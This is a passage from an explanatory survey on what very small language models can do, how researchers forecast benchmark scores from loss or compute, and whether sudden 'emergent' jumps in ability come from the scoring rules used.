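That two-point lead comes from a single benchmark, RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 79 percent on it and Pythia 1B scored 50, the same as guessing. Without RTE, Pythia 1B is ahead, 63 to 62. It was also better at grammar (83 to 76) and at grade-school science questions (56 to 42). Putting four solved examples in the prompt lowered the small model's average from 62 percent to 54 on the seven benchmarks in that comparison, although solved examples help much larger models.

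Training on simplified text reduced the model size needed for some skills but not for others. Even so, the loss roughly followed power laws in parameters, data and compute.

### Childlike language or repeated patterns

TinyStories is simple enough for a child to read, and it often repeats the same short sequences of words. Many researchers assumed that its readability explained the results, by analogy with how children learn to talk.

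*Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compares small models trained on stories at two reading levels. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote both sets of stories from the same template, one in a small child's vocabulary and the other for college-educated readers, with words such as "ephemeral" and "itinerant". A standard readability formula puts the first set at about second-grade level and the second between ninth and tenth grade. The small models had 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary, and were trained on about a billion tokens of each set for ten passes.

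The models trained on adult stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on children's stories. At 33 million parameters, they matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, as long as the story openings they were given were of the kind they had trained on. They also learned faster, scoring above 85 out of 100 for coherence after one pass through the text, when the models trained on children's stories were still well behind. If childlike language made learning easier, the models trained on children's stories should have learned faster.

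Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose that the main factor is repetition in the training text. They counted the distinct three-token sequences in each corpus and compared the coherence of each model's writing with that of its training text. Models trained on the generated stories, which have few distinct sequences, wrote text about as coherent as the stories. Models trained on ordinary web text, which has many more, wrote text clearly less coherent than their training text, even though one of the web collections is about as easy to read as the adult stories.

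This is good evidence against the childlike-language explanation but weaker evidence for the repetition explanation. The data fall into two clusters, generated stories and web text, which differ in more than repetition. Web pages come from millions of writers and include fragments and clutter that a story template never produces. To isolate the effect of repetition, someone would have to vary it while holding the rest constant.

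In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) deliberately made their simple stories varied in both syntax and content. They found that tiny models learned more efficiently from these stories than from TinyStories, which does not fit the proposal well. Perhaps variety hurts a small model only beyond a certain amount, or perhaps some kinds of variety are harmless.

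In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) held the content steady instead. They had a language model rewrite about 2 billion tokens of educational web pages in plainer words and shorter sentences, which nearly halved the number of distinct words. They then trained models with 28 to 500 million parameters on each version. As the models got smaller, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, worsened much less on the plain text than on the original. Test scores barely differed between the two versions, though. After further training on seven language tasks, the smallest models averaged 67.1 percent if they had first been trained on the plain text and 67.4 percent if they had first been trained on the original.

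Whatever the cause, the coherence that small models gain from a narrow corpus is limited to similar text. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick prompted the models trained on adult stories with the opening of a children's story, coherence dropped sharply. The models produced many three- to five-token sequences that were not in their training corpus, so they were not reciting it, but they could recombine only what it contained.

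### A language model as grader

Most of the evidence on coherence depends on scores given by a language model, and individual scores can be odd. In one TinyStories opening, Lucy is stuck on top of a wall after her ladder has fallen. In the one-layer model's completion, Lucy climbs the ladder and rescues Lucy, and GPT-4 gave this 7 out of 10 for consistency. In a two-layer model's completion, she climbs back down, and the only error is that the ladder had fallen, but GPT-4 gave it 4. Averaging over 500 completions reduces the effect of odd scores, but it can't remove a consistent bias in GPT-4's scoring.

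The graders could plausibly have a consistent preference for text like their own. GPT-4 wrote some of the stories that the small models learned to imitate, and it then graded the imitations. In the later experiment, a larger Llama model graded stories written by a smaller one. The larger model gave the adult stories 94 out of 100 for coherence and a well-filtered collection of web pages 77. The web pages may be less coherent, but a grader that favours text like its own would produce the same gap.

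Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick checked their grader's ratings of reading difficulty against human judgments and found a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the standard formula. They had no human ratings of coherence, so they compared the grader's coherence scores with their own ranking of models, which put recent large models at the top and GPT-2 near the bottom. This confirms that the grader can detect large differences, but not that a 33-million-parameter model really writes as coherently as one with 70 billion.

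Results also depend on what the grader checks. In CodeSOTA's *Small English language models*, a grader judged only whether a completed sentence was grammatical and finished. GPT-2 passed 90 times out of 100, and a model with 11 billion parameters passed 77 times. GPT-2 looks competent over one sentence but struggles to keep a story consistent. Any claim about the smallest coherent model therefore needs to specify the length of the text and the standard used to judge it.

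### General models below 100 million parameters

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't need a grader, and since 2025 several developers have tried to get very small general-purpose models to score above chance on them. Pleias' *Monad* (2025) has 56 million parameters, less than half as many as GPT-2 small. It answers in consistent English on general topics and writes out intermediate steps before answering. It scores close to 30 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. The test is long enough that luck can't explain the difference, but the margin is still small, since a student who knew one answer in fifteen and guessed the rest would do as well.

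Monad gets 8 percent on both GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and HotPotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Guessing scores almost nothing on either, so these results, though low, are also above chance. Pleias warns users to expect invented facts.

Monad depends on a specially made corpus as much as the story models do. *SYNTH* (2025) describes how Pleias built the corpus from 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteers had selected as essential. Pleias had language models turn the articles into questions with worked answers, and added arithmetic, editing and writing exercises. Monad trained on 200 billion tokens of this, or about 3,600 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Its vocabulary has fewer than 8,000 tokens, which cut the parameters used to encode them from 20 million to under 2 million. Pleias used many of the remaining parameters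 to make the model 64 layers deep, after finding that extra layers kept improving results.

The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon-H1-Tiny* (2026) also reports gains on MMLU from a deeper design, but the final design has 24 layers because the deeper one roughly halved training speed. What a model this small can do depends heavily on its training data. The 90-million-parameter base model, trained on a mix heavy in science and mathematics, gets 32.3 percent on MMLU. SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, gets 24.2 percent but does better on everyday common sense.

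Scores this close to chance are also fragile. One instruction-following version of the 90-million-parameter model scored 32.3 percent on MMLU with questions in plain text and 27.3 percent with questions in chat format, a loss of more than two thirds of its margin over guessing.

Universal Computing Research's *Small language model evaluation* makes a wider comparison, with scores rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the grammar test, models have to pick the correct sentence from two similar ones. The science questions are multiple-choice and come in an easier and a harder set.

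| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Easier science | Harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-S | 1.4 million | 32.0 | 9.0 | −4.0 |
| GPT-S2 | 5.4 million | 54.6 | 11.3 | −3.8 |
| Supra | 52 million | 59.0 | 27.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 67.5 | 19.3 | −3.4 |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 62.7 | 44.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 494 million | 68.7 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

Grammar again comes first. GPT-S2 gets most of Qwen2.5's grammar score with about 1 percent of its parameters, but none of the four smallest models beats chance on the harder science questions. The models differ in both training and size, so the rows don't form a scaling curve. A 110-million-parameter model in the same index, nanowhale, scores only 41.8 for grammar, well below GPT-S2.

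Such models can write grammatical text that is factually wrong. In a sample from SupraLabs (2026), a general model with about 50 million parameters wrote that the French word for "covenant" is "célèbre", from a Latin word meaning "to give up". The sentence is well formed and reads like a dictionary entry, but "célèbre" means "famous".

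## Predicting test scores from loss or compute

Developers who keep to one training recipe can forecast a large model's loss closely, but people usually compare models by their test scores. Researchers forecast those scores either by predicting a loss and converting it into a score (the two-stage method) or by fitting a curve to the scores themselves (the direct method). Both methods have produced accurate forecasts, mostly on tests where the small models already did better than guessing.

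### From the loss on correct answers to a score

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes how it forecast the score of a model with 405 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using at most 10²² FLOP for each. It then made the forecast in two steps:

1. For the best model at each compute budget, Meta measured the loss on the correct answers to the test questions, ignoring all other text. It fitted a straight line to this loss against the logarithm of compute.
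2. It fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy against the loss on correct answers.

Extending the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a predicted loss for the large model, and the S-curve converted that loss into a predicted score. The curve has to be S-shaped because a model with a high loss on the correct answers is close to guessing, and a model that already picks the correct answer on nearly every question can't score much higher.

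The small models covered only the lower part of the S-curve, so Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit it. The largest of these had used about a fiftieth of the large model's compute, so Meta had to extend the S-curve by a factor of only about 50 in compute, compared with 3,800 for the line. Combining the two generations assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both, although Llama 2 had different training data and split text into tokens differently.

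The forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta shows the result for just one benchmark, and the finished model, after further training, scored 96.9 percent on it. Scores are easier to forecast near the top of an S-curve. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test is 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.8))), where L is the loss on correct answers. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by 9 points when the loss is around 0.8, but by less than one point when it is around 0.4.

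### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI had already forecast a coding score from compute without using loss as an intermediate step. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem, OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. It then averaged these values across problems and fitted a power law relating the average to compute.

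This method fails if a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI published in detail and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems matters more than that miss, because the problems that small models never solve are the ones that would show whether a larger model gains a new ability.

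### A direct law from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied a similar formula to twelve benchmarks. They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, their law is

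−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Here the logarithm applies to the average accuracy, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms for individual problems. The difference is large when problems vary in difficulty. For two problems with pass rates of 90 percent and 0.1 percent, OpenAI's measure is 3.5, almost all of it from the harder problem, while the negative logarithm of the average pass rate is 0.8.

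On multiple-choice tests, Q has to be corrected for guessing. Krajewski and colleagues subtracted the chance level from the accuracy and divided the result by the largest possible gain over chance, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. They estimated the chance level by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

The made-up example below applies the law to a four-option test. The two measured scores, 40 and 55 percent, determine A and α, and the formula gives the other rows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log(Q) by 0.57.

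| Compute (FLOP) | −log(Q) | Q, corrected for chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.97 | 0.007 | 25.5% |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.83 | 0.06 | 29.4% |
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 1.61 | 0.20 | 40.0% |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 0.92 | 0.40 | 55.0% |
| 10²² | 0.52 | 0.59 | 69.5% |
| 10²³ | 0.30 | 0.74 | 80.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.17 | 0.84 | 88.3% |

A power law in −log(Q) produces an S-shaped curve for accuracy, with the fastest gains in the middle. Unlike the formulas for loss, it has no irreducible term, so it implies that enough compute would give a perfect score. That cannot be quite right for benchmarks with mislabelled questions, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version that caps accuracy below 100%.

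They fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. This is a far shorter extrapolation than Meta's or OpenAI's.

The fit also excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because luck has a large effect on such scores. In the example, this would exclude the 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ rows. The formula gives values for those rows, but nobody could have fitted it before models reached the higher scores. The law describes how fast accuracy rises once a model has begun to learn a task, but it cannot forecast when accuracy will first rise above chance.

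### Are reasoning and coding harder to forecast?

The direct law's errors differ widely between benchmarks. The last column gives the relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the model's actual score.

| Benchmark | Task | Average error (points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | choose an answer to a science question | 0.5 | 0.55% |
| ARC-Challenge | the same, with harder questions | 0.7 | 1.3% |
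| Winogrande | choose the person or thing a sentence refers to | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | choose the practical way to do something | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| ARC-Easy | choose an answer to an easier science question | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| LAMBADA | predict the last word of a passage | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| HellaSwag | choose how a scene continues | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| HumanEval | write a short program | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA | write the answer to a trivia question | 2.6 | 6.2% |
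| WebQS | write the answer to a factual question | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| GSM8K | solve an arithmetic word problem | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP | write a harder program | 1.5 | 13.4% |

Measured in points, neither coding test was unusually hard to forecast. The forecast for LBPP missed by 1.5 points, the same as for PIQA. Arithmetic reasoning and programming look hardest to forecast by relative error, but LBPP's relative error is large because the models solved only about 11 percent of its problems.

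GSM8K has the largest forecast error in points and the second largest in relative terms, but it is only one benchmark, and the errors on the others do not depend consistently on how much reasoning a test needs. TriviaQA and WebQS mainly test recall, yet their relative errors are larger than HumanEval's, while ARC-Challenge has one of the smallest. The errors are more closely related to whether the model has to write out its answer. All five benchmarks that require this have relative errors above 5 percent, and the other seven are below 4 percent. Twelve benchmarks are too few to tell whether GSM8K is hard to forecast because it requires reasoning, because the model has to write out an answer, or because its scores happened to be rising steeply.

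### More flexible curves and longer chains

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) joins several power laws end to end, with gradual or sharp breaks between them. Each segment adds constants to the formula, and with enough segments it can fit any smooth trend, so a good fit to existing models is weak evidence that it will predict the performance of a new one. A break beyond the largest model in the fit is also hard to detect from the data.

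Krajewski and colleagues compared their two-constant law with a six-constant version that has one break. Each had the smaller error on six of the twelve benchmarks. The gap was larger where the one-break law did worse, so its average error was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the simpler law. Its relative error was 13.9 percent on GSM8K and 6.7 percent on LBPP, where it had half the error of the simpler law.

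In another comparison, Krajewski and colleagues found average errors of 1.5 points for the direct law and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the gap to compounding, because converting loss to accuracy can magnify an error in the predicted loss. In the earlier S-curve example, this happens on the steep part of the curve.

This doesn't rule out the two-stage method, which can do well when researchers fit it carefully to each task. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses separate curves for 17 tasks to predict the loss on answers from compute, and then accuracy from that loss. It combines these predictions into an overall score for 22 tasks. For one model, it predicted 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. But the method needs a suitable loss to predict. On a multiple-choice test, this is the loss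 on the correct option, but a programming problem has many correct solutions, so it is less clear which text to measure the loss on.

### Why most tasks looked unpredictable

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used a two-stage method with ordinary loss on web text instead of the loss on answers. Their formula for the average error rate over a set of tests is

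error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Equal reductions in loss bring larger and larger reductions in error, although each further reduction in loss costs more compute. The formula predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, from models that together took about a twentieth of its compute. Forecasting loss was cheaper, needing only about 1/300 of the target's compute.

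Lourie and colleagues used the same models and tests when they found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39 percent) improved predictably. They looked at each task separately and sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- On inverse tasks, accuracy fell as the loss improved.
- On nonmonotonic tasks, accuracy changed direction along the way.
- Noisy tasks improved overall, but with so much scatter that a forecast would be unreliable.
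- Trendless tasks showed no clear change.
- Breakthrough tasks stayed flat and then rose steeply.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gadre and colleagues kept only 17 of the 46 tasks, those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This removed most tasks that the small models could not do at all. They then averaged the scores on the 17 tasks, which lets forecasting errors cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each missed by about 4 points and the errors were independent, the forecast of the average would miss by only about 1 point. They also note that individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

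Similar choices explain much of the difference between the findings of Lourie and colleagues and those of Krajewski and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct law only to runs clearly above chance, all from one training recipe. The law's formula is also S-shaped, so it can describe a steep rise that Lourie and colleagues would count as a breakthrough. Training data matters too. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models only on C4, a collection of web pages, accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance on just eight of the twelve benchmarks, and the models did no better than guessing on mathematics and code. Several benchmarks that had followed the law in the first set of models showed no trend in the second.

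These differences don't explain the tasks on which accuracy falls or changes direction. Such tasks are probably rarer in a set of popular benchmarks than in a broad collection, because developers tend to adopt benchmarks on which better models score higher. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to one group of models and tests. Neither it nor the direct law's success on twelve benchmarks establishes the chance that a new reasoning test will scale smoothly.

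Lourie and colleagues also found that a task's trend can depend on details of the experiment. They compared ten tasks used by two research groups, and for three of them the groups' results showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one group's results but improved smoothly in the other's, and the groups had used different numbers of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but seemed to show none in the other, because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

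The choice of text used to measure loss can also change which training dataset looks better, as the earlier example of web pages and computer code showed. Comparisons are safer when all the models share the same training data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, two versions of the Transformer trained on the same text followed the same curve of ARC-Easy accuracy against loss, even though one was harder to train.

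Across models from different developers, by contrast, loss on general text predicts reasoning poorly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They then had each model read worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded, for example, how often its most probable next token matched the solution. A combination of such measures gave an average correlation of 0.81 on tests not used to choose the combination. Similar measures also roughly halved the error in forecasting accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold range of compute.

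### Answers that a model has to write

None of the 46 tasks requires a model to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied tasks that do in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), using 128 GSM8K problems, 128 competition mathematics problems and the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how likely a model was to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred. Testing with many attempts can therefore detect progress that testing with one would almost always miss.

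One study used progressively larger Pythia models to forecast the GSM8K results of the largest one. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, or about 30 if the target had 10,000 attempts per problem. Even then, the typical error was about 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5 percent, an error of that size would put the forecast at 3.7 or 6.7 percent.

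Schaeffer and colleagues also tried forecasting from the probability that a model gave to a correct written solution. Their formula's constants stayed stable even when they fitted it to models with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as those from compute alone.

The factor of 100 is not a general rule. OpenAI forecast HumanEval results over a factor of 1,000 in compute, but only for problems that its small models could sometimes solve. A forecast can also fail over a much shorter range. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, which used 10²³ FLOP and scored 25.9 percent. A standard fit predicted a score 12 points too low, even when it included models with a tenth of the compute. Those models had barely begun to solve the problems, so their scores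 gave little indication of how fast accuracy would rise.

van Adrichem and colleagues got around this by making the problems easier. They showed a model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token the small model wrote. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored close to zero without it. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7 percent, whereas without help the scores stayed near zero until about 10²² FLOP.

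One formula for predicting test scores treats showing a model part of the solution as interchangeable with adding compute. Suppose revealing another tenth of the solution improves accuracy as much as tripling the compute. A small model that sees half the solution then scores like an unaided model with 3⁵, or 243, times its compute. Researchers can test small models with different amounts of help, trace a curve that unaided scores would not reveal, and use it to predict a large model's score without help.

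Van Adrichem and colleagues used the third method to predict the largest Delphi model's score from models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. The prediction was within 3 points over a 1,000-fold extrapolation in compute, while a standard fit to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several groups of models and three tests (GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions), hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers concentrated on cases where some models scored zero and others did not, which is where standard fits do worst. The method also requires worked solutions, and the exchange rate between help and compute is only roughly constant. Still, it can forecast scores while unaided models remain at the floor, which the direct law cannot.

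### Learning from many public models

Few researchers can afford to train a whole series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes from the same developer. Scores on eight common benchmarks were so closely related that three measures combining them captured about 97 percent of the variation. The main measure, which accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, reflected general ability. Another emphasised mathematics and coding, and the last reflected mostly programming.

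Within each family, the general measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differed between families. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how efficiently developers turn compute into ability. They fitted S-shaped curves that predict scores on harder tasks from the three measures, so one forecast can use models from all families.

They tested the method on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, fitting the curves to weaker models and using them to predict the scores of stronger ones. The table gives the typical error in points, calculated from their published mean squared errors.

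| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from the three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The method also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on two tests of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. The forecasts for the four tasks in the table held up on models released over the following months, which is stronger evidence than a fit to models that already existed.

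Unlike Meta's and OpenAI's forecasts, this one predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier ones, so someone has to train the model first or predict its easier scores separately. Ruan and colleagues note that their laws don't directly apply to decisions about pretraining. Benchmark questions that leak into training data could also distort the measures.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* goes back to predicting scores from pretraining compute, but estimates the scores of the best models rather than those of a typical one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 7,000 public models, most of which had received further training after pretraining. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98 percent of the scores at any given amount of compute. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it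 against models from the next.

On four of the tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Two of the four, BBH and MuSR, test multi-step reasoning, so not all reasoning scores drift over time. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the boundary kept rising. The best models pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP could be expected to solve about 54 percent of these problems, but boundaries fitted to earlier models had been too low for later ones. Base models also scored far below the boundary on these problems, while on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they were already close to it. Training after pretraining had raised scores much more in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, and a forecast based only on pretraining compute leaves out any later improvement in that training.

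## Sudden jumps in ability and what produces them

Forecasts of test scores fail most badly when the small models they are fitted to have not yet begun to succeed at a task. On some tasks, scores stay at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers have proposed two main causes for these jumps. The scoring rule can hide gradual progress until a model is nearly perfect, or the model itself can change quickly, which is called abrupt learning. A different scoring rule can smooth out the first kind of jump but not the second.

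### Abilities that only larger models had

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these jumps from earlier studies. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models".

| Task | Models near chance | First models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | smaller versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOP), LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³ FLOP) |
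| MMLU | models up to about 10 billion parameters (10²² FLOP) | models with 70 to 280 billion parameters (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) |
| Word in Context | GPT-3 and Chinchilla at their largest (about 5 × 10²³ FLOP) | PaLM with 540 billion parameters (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |

The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When OpenAI's GPT-3 failed this test, its developers suspected its design and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the usual one-directional design, after Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

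Wei and colleagues stress that these thresholds are not fixed, since better training data can lower them. For example, models in their survey trained with 10²² FLOP or less scored no better than chance on MMLU, but Allen-Zhu's plain Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 44.5 percent after about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP of training.

They also count a technique as emergent if it helps only above a certain size. Their main example for reasoning is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write intermediate steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, it did no better than asking LaMDA for the answer directly until the model reached about 10²³ training FLOP and 68 billion parameters. The threshold depends on training. When other researchers trained LaMDA models to write intermediate steps, instead of only prompting for them, the steps helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million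 parameters upward.

### When only a perfect answer counts

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ. A rule that accepts only perfect answers measures pⁿ, while a rule that counts wrong tokens measures n × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two rules give:

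| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right, and that the model's errors are independent. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase raises the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points, while the second raises it by 42.

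Longer answers also delay the rise in accuracy. The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. To get five tokens right as often as one, a model needs one fifth of the loss per token. If that loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, a five-token answer needs a model about 210 times larger than a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. Someone who tested only models below that size would see hardly any progress.

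Tests with few questions make the flat part look even flatter. A model with p = 0.2 gets all five tokens of an answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When they required every digit to be right, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

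They also generated more test problems to measure low accuracies more precisely. Even the smallest model solved some problems, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as pⁿ predicts. This is strong evidence that the scoring rule produced the arithmetic jumps, because the models and their answers stayed the same.

The formula is only an approximation, because errors on different digits are not independent. If a model with p = 0.5 got half its sums entirely right and the other half entirely wrong, its accuracy would be 50 percent, not the 3 percent the formula gives.

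The probability of the right token also doesn't fully determine whether a model writes it. Many developers have models always write the most probable token, and a right token with a probability of 0.28 could rank first or third. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often the right token ranks first, using 24 models from four families. The negative logarithm of that share fell as a power law in model size, about as regularly as the loss does. Raising the share to the nth power gives the same kind of late rise, so the argument also works for models that always write the most probable token.

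Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to check how widely the explanation might apply. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. The percentage is weak evidence on its own, because common scoring rules will appear in most jumps whatever the cause. Stronger evidence comes from the fact that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several rules, and scores under the other rules rarely jump.

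Researchers have also produced sudden jumps deliberately. Small image-recognition models improved gradually at classifying single images, but showed an apparently emergent ability when they had to classify several images in a row without a mistake.

Partial credit may not measure the ability anyone cares about. A model that answers 399 instead of 400 is close but has every digit wrong. Another model might get the first digit of a sum right from the rough size of the numbers without being able to add. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei defends the original reports by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. That is a good reason to report accuracy, but it doesn't show that anything in the models changed suddenly.

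### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to smooth

The pⁿ argument does not cover tests in which the model picks one answer from a list. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring rules as an explanation and called it incomplete because several of the jumps they reported were on such tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that accuracy on these tests is also all-or-nothing, because the model gets no credit until it rates the right option above all the others. For LaMDA, they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all the options, and the jumps they examined disappeared.

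Later work by Schaeffer and colleagues makes this remedy look weaker. In a 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, they pointed out that a score depends on the probabilities of the specific wrong options as well as the right one. To measure how much this matters, they checked how closely the score on each question tracked training compute across five model families.

On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. Only about 40 percent of questions showed that close a correlation when the measure was the right answer's share of the probability given to the available options. The percentage was similar for the Brier score and lower for accuracy.

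These fluctuations do not cancel out when averaged over questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy may change, depending on whether either option was close to beating the right one. The probabilities of right and wrong options also tend to rise together as compute increases, perhaps because a better model treats more of the options as plausible answers. Even a smooth score can therefore be hard to forecast, because it combines a predictable quantity with several less predictable ones.

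### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in ability that remained when they used a smoother score. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model and tested it on twelve benchmarks, six in each language.

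At a given loss, models of different sizes got about the same scores. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K's arithmetic word problems in English and Chinese. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

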